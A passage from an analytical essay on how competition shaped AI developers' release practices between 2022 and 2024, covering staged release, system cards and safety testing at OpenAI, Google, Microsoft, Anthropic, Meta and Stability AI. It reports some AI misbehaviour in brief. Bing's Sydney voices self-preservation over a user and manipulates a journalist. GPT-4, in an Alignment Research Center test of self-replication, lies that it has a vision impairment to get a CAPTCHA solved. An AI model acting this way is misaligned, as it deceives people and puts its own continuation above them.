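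Internal documents could settle much of this. A plan from before August to end the waitlist in September would support OpenAI's explanation, as would an error-rate target for the filters that the company had set in advance and then met. If OpenAI had planned a later date and moved it up after August 22, competition would be the better explanation. Sign-up data would also help, because OpenAI would have had a reason to hurry if a smaller share of invited people joined after Stable Diffusion came out. Based on the public dates alone, Stable Diffusion probably hastened a step that OpenAI was going to take anyway. The case that competition mattered is stronger for the rule on faces than for the waitlist.

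### Google's slower release of Imagen

Google faced the same rivals but moved much more slowly. When it announced Imagen in May 2022, it declined to release the code or a public demonstration. Google Research's *Imagen* cites the risk of misuse and the model's training data, part of which came from LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions that included pornography and racist slurs. In small internal tests, the model also tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google wanted further safeguards before public use. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a filtered part of LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, and released it three months after Google's announcement.

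In November 2022, Google previewed two very limited demonstrations of its image models, one that let users design an imaginary city and another that let them design a dancing monster (9to5Google, *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories*, 2022). In May 2023, Google offered Imagen to business customers, but only those in its trusted tester programme (Yang, *Google Cloud advances generative AI at I/O*, 2023). It added image generation to some of its other products over the following months, and in early 2024 it opened Imagen 2 to users of its chatbot Bard in most countries. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* describes red-teaming, filters against violent and sexual images, and an invisible watermark.

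Google began offering image generation in its chatbot about twenty months after announcing Imagen. This is some evidence that an open rival doesn't force every developer to open up. But Google was not selling an image generator in 2022, so it had no customers to lose, while OpenAI had just started charging for one. Google also had a valuable reputation to protect, so its caution may have made commercial sense.

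### Why one open release weakens other developers' gates

A developer gates a model mainly to keep it from people who would misuse it. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, those people can use that one instead. The developer then prevents much less harm by gating its own model, but still turns away paying customers.

Suppose a waitlist prevents 100 harmful images a day and loses the developer 100 customers a day. If an equivalent open model then appears and people use it to make 90 of those images, the waitlist prevents only ten. The developer still loses at least as many customers, and may well lose more, because people who would once have waited can go elsewhere. A developer that cares about safety as much as before may still decide that the waitlist is no longer worth keeping.

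This argument for opening up depends on how closely the open model matches the restricted one. The Algorithmic Bridge observed that DALL·E 2 gave good results, especially photorealistic ones, from simple prompts, whereas its rivals required more skillful prompting. Realistic pictures are the most useful for deception, so OpenAI's access restrictions probably still prevented some harm after August. Restrictions can also give people time to prepare, even if they later fail. Small added risks can also accumulate over successive releases.

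The argument is also weaker for filters than for waitlists. Even if an unfiltered model exists elsewhere, a filter on a hosted service spares users pictures they didn't ask for and protects the developer from blame for what people make on its computers. A filter also doesn't turn away every new customer.

### Galactica, LLaMA and Llama 2

On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources. It published the model's weights and a public demonstration. Users soon found that Galactica could produce false scientific text that sounded authoritative, including invented references. Meta took the demonstration down after three days but left the weights available to researchers. It seems to have withdrawn the demonstration because of public criticism, not a rival's launch.

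Meta was more restrictive with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that it announced on February 24, 2023. To prevent misuse, it said, it licensed the weights only for noncommercial use and required researchers to apply for access, which it granted case by case. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks.

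About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept its application process, saying it still believed this approach balanced responsibility with openness. Anyone who meant to misuse the model now had little reason to apply, so the process mainly restrained people who were unwilling to use a leaked file, such as cautious researchers and companies worried about legal risk.

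The leak mattered more because the models were small. Meta had also limited OPT-175B to approved researchers, but that model needed a rack of expensive chips. Within about ten days of the LLaMA leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had announced Alpaca, a version retrained to follow instructions. The retraining cost less than $600, far less than training a model from scratch.

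On July 18, 2023, Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, to nearly anyone who accepted its licence. Less than five months earlier, Meta had been selecting individual researchers for access to the original LLaMA. The Llama 2 licence allowed free commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission.

It is unclear how much the leak contributed to this change. It had shown that gating downloadable weights didn't work well and given Meta some months to see what people did with LLaMA. Other developers had also released capable models for commercial use by then, including Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Meta also had commercial reasons. It earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it little revenue, and a free model put pressure on companies that charged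 for theirs. Political pressure is a poor explanation, because in June two US senators had criticised Meta for the leak and asked how it had assessed the risks.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights think broad access is the better norm, so they don't see themselves as abandoning a good norm under pressure. When Meta released Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness makes software safer because more people can examine it and fix problems. Solaiman also finds that downloadable models allow more robust research, while users of a hosted model can usually do little more than send requests and read the results.

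The other main argument concerns power. Only a few companies have the data and computing power to build large models, and Solaiman notes that they can impose the values of their home regions on users elsewhere. These companies rarely employ the people whom AI harms most. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told Sifted that people in India, Thailand and other countries would most likely use his company's models instead of gated ones from private companies. *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* praises Stable Diffusion's release as closer to "open AI" than OpenAI's release of DALL·E.

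Open weights help people use and adapt a model more than they help people create one. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a cluster of 4,000 expensive chips, so the public could modify the model but not easily train a replacement.

Misuse is the more serious objection. Mostaque dismissed it by saying that some people are unpleasant and weird. That is true, but it doesn't address how much harm they can do with a better tool, or what happens when a developer changes its mind. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Stability AI put tighter limits on sexual images in version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion in November 2022, and that some users accused it of censorship. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* points out that people can remove later protections or use older versions.

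### Access changed more than documents and filters

Access norms changed most. Stability AI went from a hosted test to open weights within weeks, OpenAI ended its waitlist for DALL·E 2, and Meta stopped selecting researchers individually. OpenAI still kept control of DALL·E 2 by keeping its weights private. In November 2022, it widened access further by letting developers build the model into their own software. By then, DALL·E had more than 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

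Content filters survived, though some became looser. Even Stable Diffusion came with one, which was on by default and easy to adjust, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. ActuIA noted that users could also turn it off. OpenAI kept its ban on sexual and violent images when it began to accept photos of faces. It relaxed other image rules in 2025, when rivals such as xAI were more permissive, but The Decoder also pointed to US political pressure against content moderation.

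Developers also kept publishing documentation for their models. Stability AI released a model card with Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI published system cards for DALL·E 2 and, in 2023, DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports an analysis of more than 100,000 requests from an early trial. About 3,500 images showed public figures, sometimes when the user hadn't named one, so OpenAI lengthened its list of blocked names and added a program to detect and remove such images.

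Meta published a model card and safety results with Llama 2, and more than 350 people took part in its red-teaming. Meta released the 70-billion-parameter version but held back the 34-billion-parameter version, saying it hadn't had enough time to red-team it.

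## ChatGPT and the responses of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, 2022–2023

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. The chatbot threatened web search, which had earned Google $120 billion in the first nine months of that year, whereas Stable Diffusion had disrupted a market that barely existed. By late March 2023, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all let outside users try chatbots of their own.

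| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Google | Announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic | Trained the first version of Claude and kept it for research |
| August 2022 | OpenAI | Finished training GPT-4 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI | Launched ChatGPT, based on the older GPT-3.5 |
| December 2022 | Google | Declared a "code red", according to press reports |
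| February 6, 2023 | Google | Announced Bard and gave it to selected testers |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft | Launched Bing Chat with a waitlist |
| February 17, 2023 | Microsoft | Limited the length of Bing Chat conversations |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | Released GPT-4 with a system card |
| March 14, 2023 | Anthropic | Released Claude to businesses that applied |
| March 21, 2023 | Google | Opened a waitlist for Bard in the US and UK |
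| May 2023 | Microsoft, Google | Dropped their waitlists |

### Why OpenAI launched in November

OpenAI began building ChatGPT in early 2022 to improve its language models, as Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT*. GPT-3 often failed to do what people wanted, and conversations would supply steady human feedback for retraining. But the first testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI tried to build specialised chatbots for professionals instead, found it lacked the right data, and went back to the general chatbot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted he had doubted it would work.

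OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 mainly to stop other companies from upstaging it, according to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison's summary of a February 2023 New York Times article. The Times reported that executives gave staff about two weeks to get the chatbot ready and hoped that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. The Atlantic later reported that staff had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, but it told Kahn that this was a coincidence.

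These accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders, but they are consistent with each other. If they are right, the ChatGPT launch that shocked the industry was itself a response to competition from a company that had not yet released anything.

Anyone with a free account could use ChatGPT from the first day. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and said it could write plausible nonsense, answer a question in one wording but not in another, and sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. A separate filter blocked some unsafe content, but OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. The company wrote that training on human feedback had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers, but it gave no figures. It published no system card, although it had published one for DALL·E 2 seven months earlier.

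OpenAI probably thought there was little new to test, because customers could already use GPT-3.5 models in their own software. But ChatGPT's free chat window made this technology available to people who couldn't program or wouldn't have paid. Within weeks, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were plausible but wrong. Researchers at the security company Check Point got the chatbot to write every part of a cyberattack, from the phishing email to the malicious code.

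OpenAI's staff didn't expect ChatGPT to attract many users. In a betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users after five days, and by early February more than 30 million, according to the Times. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise that it had launched. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that the board didn't know about the launch in advance and learned of it on Twitter. She also accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of repeated dishonesty.

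OpenAI does not seem to have meant to start a race. It treated the launch as too minor for much internal scrutiny, so some of the people most likely to ask for a system card had no chance to.

### Is gradual public deployment a safety practice?

OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, meaning that it releases each system, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next, more capable one. On this view, keeping models in the laboratory until they seem perfect is riskier, because the company will discover its mistakes only when the models are powerful.

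Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, defended the approach by giving Kahn the example of GPT-3. OpenAI had most feared political disinformation, but the most common misuse was advertising spam. It also hadn't foreseen that writing software would become one of the model's most popular uses. Murati added that society would adapt more easily to powerful AI if people encountered weaker versions first.

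The GPT-3 example is good evidence that outside use teaches a developer things its own staff would miss. But OpenAI learned those lessons while it still restricted access to GPT-3, and it could have learned a good deal about ChatGPT from 50,000 invited users. Although ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than earlier models, far more people used it. Murati's argument about adaptation supports increasing models' abilities gradually, but it doesn't obviously support launching to everyone at once.

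Kahn reported that critics compared OpenAI's approach to handing out loaded guns to find out whether people would shoot one another. Others objected that a public launch changes what competitors do. If ChatGPT itself harmed nobody but led three other companies to shorten their safety reviews, OpenAI could not detect that effect by studying its own users.

One defence of the launch is that someone would have released a popular chatbot soon anyway. Meta had put one online in August 2022. DeepMind had described another, Sparrow, which could look up current information on the internet, as The Decoder noted in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Time that he was considering a private test of Sparrow in 2023. If a race was coming, it may be better for it to start while the models are weak. This defence works only if the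 launch brought the race forward without also making it faster by drawing in money and staff that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Google's reaction suggests that the launch did make the race faster, at least somewhat.

Some former employees doubted that safety was OpenAI's real motive. One told Kahn that the company often used talk of safety to hide business concerns, and cited how quickly it had lifted the limits on DALL·E 2. OpenAI again attributed that decision to its safety testing. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, denied that the company had neglected safety and said it was doing more safety work than before. The employee's account is some evidence that competition hastened the opening of DALL·E 2, but it is one anonymous recollection.

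### Google held back LaMDA, then hurried Bard

Google had been able to build a chatbot like ChatGPT for some time. It announced LaMDA in May 2021 but let the public try only narrow demonstrations, starting with small groups of users in August 2022. At a meeting that December, staff asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had to act "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that the system would give convincing but wrong answers. Another executive, James Manyika, warned of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" at a conference that month, RTInsights reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*.

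Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Search brought in about 60 percent of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertisements. US government lawyers pursued this point in their antitrust case against the company. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan testified at the trial that Google had been keeping its AI "behind the covers" while gradually developing it (Fortune, 2023). The lawyers argued that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for Bing became public, and then declared a code red to put generative AI into all its major products.

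The government had its own reason to describe Google's caution as complacency, because it wanted to show that a monopolist had been slow to innovate. Press reports also date the code red to December, before Microsoft announced its new investment in OpenAI, which suggests that ChatGPT alone was enough to alarm Google. Still, Google may have followed staged release so patiently before 2022 partly because it had no serious competitor in search. In the earlier payoff example, a lab without a serious competitor loses little by testing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is holding back on principle.

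In January 2023, the Times described an internal Google presentation on how the company would respond to ChatGPT. Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly, and product teams would find ways to do some reviews themselves. The company planned to launch 20 new products that year and to demonstrate a version of search with a chatbot. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for meetings on the strategy, according to AI News (2023). Google told the Times that it was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

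Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. He called the change at Google disappointing but didn't mention that the launch of ChatGPT had prompted it.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, on February 6. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reporters noticed the error two days later, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Some investors may have been reacting to a dull presentation or to Microsoft's launch the day before, but the fall shows that the reputational risk Google had cited was real.

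Google kept using staged release. Selected testers had Bard for six weeks before anyone could join a waitlist, and the waitlist lasted another seven. Pichai told staff in March that 80,000 of them had helped test it. Google also published an overview by Manyika of how Bard worked and what its limits were, but the overview contained no test results.

Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google employees and read internal documents, according to 9to5Google. In internal feedback, one employee had called Bard a "pathological liar", and another had written that it was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Workers told Bloomberg that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could kill the diver. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) also covered the complaints.

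More seriously, Bloomberg reported that members of the team that checked products against Google's AI principles had submitted a risk assessment before the launch, concluding that Bard wasn't ready, and that their manager, Jen Gennai, had overruled it. In December she had told staff that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. She said products would still need a perfect score for child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness.

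Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and warnings to users. Google said it was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI principles. Both versions could be true, because a company can add safeguards in response to a review and still launch a product that the reviewers wanted to stop. Some complaints from staff are also to be expected when tens of thousands of people test an unfinished product.

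The evidence that competition changed Google's conduct is nevertheless much stronger than the evidence about DALL·E 2. The Times saw a presentation that tied looser reviews to a rival's launch. In about six weeks, Google went from defending its caution to planning a faster process, although LaMDA had not become noticeably safer.

### Microsoft and the Sydney conversations

Microsoft's Bing had about 3 percent of the search market, while Google had more than 90 percent. Microsoft therefore had little to lose if its chatbot proved embarrassing, and it estimated that each extra percentage point of search advertising was worth $2 billion a year. On February 7, 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, launched a version of Bing with a chatbot. He declared that the race in search had begun and told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

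Microsoft used a waitlist and described some testing in advance, including a tool that imitated hostile users in large numbers of conversations with the chatbot. But within days users found that long conversations could go badly wrong. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney after an internal code name, insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that it would probably put its own survival before his. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a journalist at the Times, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

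On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model and that most people found their answers within five questions. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it relaxed them further over the following months. Microsoft reacted quickly once the public had found the problem, which is roughly how gradual deployment is supposed to work. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would have been impossible to discover in the laboratory.

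But Microsoft had already received a warning from a user, who complained on its support forum in November 2022 that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was rude and had told them that reporting it was useless. Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had been testing chat features under that name in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the approval of the deployment safety board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI that was supposed to review new models before their release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that small tests had included an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's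 independent directors learned of the breach from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

The Journal also reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing before training the model further, because it might give inaccurate or strange answers. Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI's caution therefore did little to protect Bing's users, because OpenAI had given the model to a partner in more of a hurry.

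Microsoft was rushing to release OpenAI's models before ChatGPT launched. In a recording of an October 2022 meeting obtained by the newsletter Platformer, a Microsoft vice-president, John Montgomery, told the company's ethics and society team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft had just cut that team from about 30 people to seven, and it disbanded the rest in March 2023. The company said it remained committed to responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on it elsewhere in the company. Competition probably still caused the rush, but it was Microsoft's long-standing competition with Google for search users, not a sudden shock.

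### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, well before ChatGPT existed. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had now begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

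On March 14, Anthropic let businesses apply for access to Claude through an API. Some consumers could use Claude through partners such as Quora, a question-and-answer company. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had early access to both Claude and GPT-4. Anthropic did not publish a model card until July, when it released one with Claude 2 and opened a website where people in the US and UK could use the chatbot directly.

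By waiting, Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial advantage. It might have had the first popular chatbot, but OpenAI gained the lead among consumers and a name that people used for chatbots in general. The delay can't have been purely a sacrifice, though, because Anthropic was a small company in 2022 with limited computing power and might have struggled to serve millions of free users. It also didn't explain the delay publicly until the month the delay ended.

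Anthropic held Claude back while a release would have advanced the public frontier, and released it once rivals had advanced that frontier themselves. This is a sensible rule for a company that fears accelerating a race, since its own release then adds less. But it also allows one rival's launch to end the restraint, which in this case took less than four months. Later safety frameworks put similar conditions in writing as competitor clauses.

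Anthropic's silence may have helped to start the race. If rumours of its chatbot pushed OpenAI to launch, OpenAI was responding to a product that Anthropic had decided not to release. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which hidden progress makes firms less willing to hold back, fits this episode well. A public announcement that Claude existed and would stay private might have reduced the pressure on OpenAI to launch, or increased it by confirming that a rival had a working chatbot.

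### GPT-4's months of testing

OpenAI treated GPT-4 very differently from ChatGPT. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. Its system card described six months of safety research, risk assessment and improvement before the launch. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and international security, tried to make the model produce harmful output. OpenAI published the card, about 60 pages long, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) on the day of release.

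OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released one and published both versions' answers to the same dangerous requests. In one example, the early version suggested ways to kill many people with only one dollar, while the released version refused. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, GPT-4 produced it 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

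The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. Its researchers let the model run code and reason in steps, and gave it tasks such as carrying out a targeted phishing attack and setting up a language model on a new server. They found it ineffective at replicating on its own. In one test, it needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The centre could not retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and it tested an earlier version that could not handle texts as long as the final version could. The result therefore gave only indirect reassurance about the model released to the public.

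In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also considered the effect on its competitors, which is unusual in a document of this kind. It worried that racing dynamics could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI development, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work. Expert forecasters whom it asked to compare launch plans predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce this "acceleration risk", as would a quieter announcement than the one for GPT-3. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement has limited effect when a product gives many people access to a new ability. That description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI didn't name it.

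OpenAI released GPT-4 without the further delay. It did not publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay would have been worthwhile. The passage shows that OpenAI had considered the race objection in some detail and had evidence that waiting would help.

GPT-4 is the best example of careful testing continuing under competitive pressure in early 2023. Testing began before ChatGPT's release and continued for more than three months after it, while customers waited eagerly for the next model. The length of this testing later became a point of comparison for the much shorter tests that some outside testers described in 2025. OpenAI also partly staged the release. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model at once, developers joined a waitlist, and most users had to wait until September for image analysis, which had raised concerns about identifying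 people from photographs.

But it was easy for OpenAI to be careful with GPT-4, because it had a large lead and ChatGPT was already bringing in users with an older model. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is large. GPT-4's test period fits that theory, but it can't show what OpenAI would have done if Google had been about to launch something better.

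Microsoft had also shortened the wait for some people. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and its system card, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on a version of the model for five weeks. Bing's users therefore had access to it before OpenAI published the system card, and users in the Indian tests had it even earlier.

In the technical report that contained the card, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It had published GPT-3's size and a description of its training data in 2020. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, although he expected safety to matter more in time. OpenAI had not clearly breached the documentation norm, because model cards may leave out proprietary details. Competition did not reduce what OpenAI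 disclosed about GPT-4's dangers, since its account of them was far longer than anything it had published before.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the dispute it caused

*Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, tries to explain what companies communicate when they delay a release or publish a long system card. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it doesn't follow through on them. Giving up revenue for safety is harder to fake than saying that safety matters.

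Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test its models. It can sink costs in advance, for example by building a test facility. It can accept instalment costs, which it keeps paying in the future, such as the cost of continuing outside verification. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it pays at first but may recover later, such as an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

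"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats Anthropic's delay of Claude as an instalment cost, because the company gave up future revenue that it could not expect to recover. It argues that the delay showed Anthropic wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The paper rates OpenAI's signals less highly. It says that researchers received the GPT-4 system card well, but that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it, because competitors had responded by speeding up or getting around their own reviews. It cites Google's Green Lane as an example.

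This helps separate serious restraint from publicity, but it fits Claude imperfectly because a signal works only if others receive it. In 2022, Anthropic had not told the public that it was withholding a chatbot, so its restraint could not reassure other companies. It explained the delay only when it was about to launch. The delay is therefore more useful as evidence of Anthropic's intentions in 2022 than it was as a way to influence its rivals.

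Toner was still on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared. Futurism reported that Altman reprimanded her in an email seen by the Times, arguing that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public could interpret the intentions of companies and countries. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, drawing on an account in The New Yorker, Altman then tried to get her off the board by setting its members against one another.

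The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in Willison (2023), thought the paper was only a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary board majority that he could use to appoint friendly directors. A law firm that OpenAI's next board hired to review the firing concluded that the directors had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Toner and her allies instead emphasised Altman's lack of candour, including about the launch of ChatGPT and OpenAI's safety processes.

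The dispute is therefore poor evidence that the board tried to slow OpenAI's releases. It does show that publicly criticizing a company's release decisions could harm an insider, even when the criticism appears in a paper aimed mostly at policymakers. Toner had a personal stake in the later argument about Altman, but other sources support the paper's claims about Google's fast-track reviews and Claude's delay.

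### The outcome for each norm

| Release | Staged release | Documentation | Pre-deployment testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Dropped; open to everyone on the first day | Reduced to a list of limits | Some beta testing; no published safety results |
| Bard (Google) | Kept, but much faster than for LaMDA | Overview without test results | Large internal test; managers overruled a negative review |
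| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Waitlist for about twelve weeks | GPT-4's card came five weeks late | Some testing; earlier trials skipped the joint review |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Held back for about a year, then gated | No card until Claude 2 | Long internal research and an outside test |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Text first, images later | Long system card on time; technical details withheld | Six months, with outside experts |

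The shock most clearly weakened Google's testing norm. The company had a working review process, but after ChatGPT became popular, managers lowered the standard and overruled the reviewers. Because Google kept the outward steps of a staged release, the change would have been hard to see without leaks.

Microsoft probably breached the joint review before the shock, and OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT because it feared a possible launch by a rival. Neither case fits a model in which firms keep to their norms until a competitor surprises them. Anthropic kept its norm the longest and openly stated its reason for giving it up. It still used a reduced form of staged release, controlling who could use Claude, but it no longer delayed release for its own sake.

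OpenAI's launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the most useful comparison because the same company handled both within four months. It skipped the waitlist and system card for ChatGPT, whose model it considered old and harmless, but kept the long test and the card for GPT-4, which it considered new and potentially dangerous. This suggests that OpenAI applied its norms according to what a model could do. The norms did not cover how many people used such a model or how competitors reacted, which were the things ChatGPT changed most.

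## Promises to governments and the launch of GPT-4o, 2023–2024

Before mid-2023, few companies had promised in writing to publish system cards or complete set tests, so a developer that skipped a card or cut its tests short usually broke no promise. That changed on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12, and Apple joined in July 2024. In its September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments a bridge to government action. The companies said they meant to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

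### The White House commitments

The White House published the July text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three of the eight commitments concern release, though none of the eight mentions staged release. Companies promised to red-team their models internally and externally, with help from independent experts, for all major public releases. They would give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the model's use of tools and physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and social harms such as bias. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results, and to reward outsiders who found flaws in their systems.

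The White House's introduction is stricter than the commitments that follow it. It describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, which includes external testing and publishing the results. The commitments imply but don't state that red-teaming comes before release. They set no minimum length for the tests, no rule about who picks the outside experts, no result that would stop a release and no deadline for the reports. Companies may sensibly leave out findings about dangerous abilities that would be irresponsible to publish, but each company decides for itself which findings those are.

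The July promises on red-teaming and reports also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. The September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to models more powerful than the company's own best. If the best model on the market scores 100 on some measure of overall power and a company's own best scores 80, the September wording would cover a new model from that company that scores 95, but the July wording wouldn't. Neither would cover a cheap model that scores 75, even if it reached a hundred million people. ChatGPT's launch would probably have fallen outside both, because it gave a mass audience a model much like ones already on sale.

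The September text does not specify whether the wider scope also applied to the first seven companies. It loosened another part by requiring companies to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant" to the model's abilities and use.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to outside testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

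The next summit, in Seoul, produced a longer text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to it on May 21, 2024, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had also signed the White House list or would keep to it. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, then the only Chinese signatory. The UK government's official page shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

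The main new element was a limit on risk. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The table compares this text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces in full, with the White House's July version.

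| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Red-teaming for major releases, with no minimum length | Risk assessment before deployment, and during training "as appropriate" |
| Outside testers | Independent experts help with red-teaming | External red-teaming for severe and novel threats; other outside results considered "as appropriate" |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model, with no deadline | Abilities, limits and suitable uses, with no deadline |
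| What stops a release | Nothing specified | Risk above a threshold that the company sets |
| Models covered | More powerful than any released model | As capable as the most advanced models, or more so |

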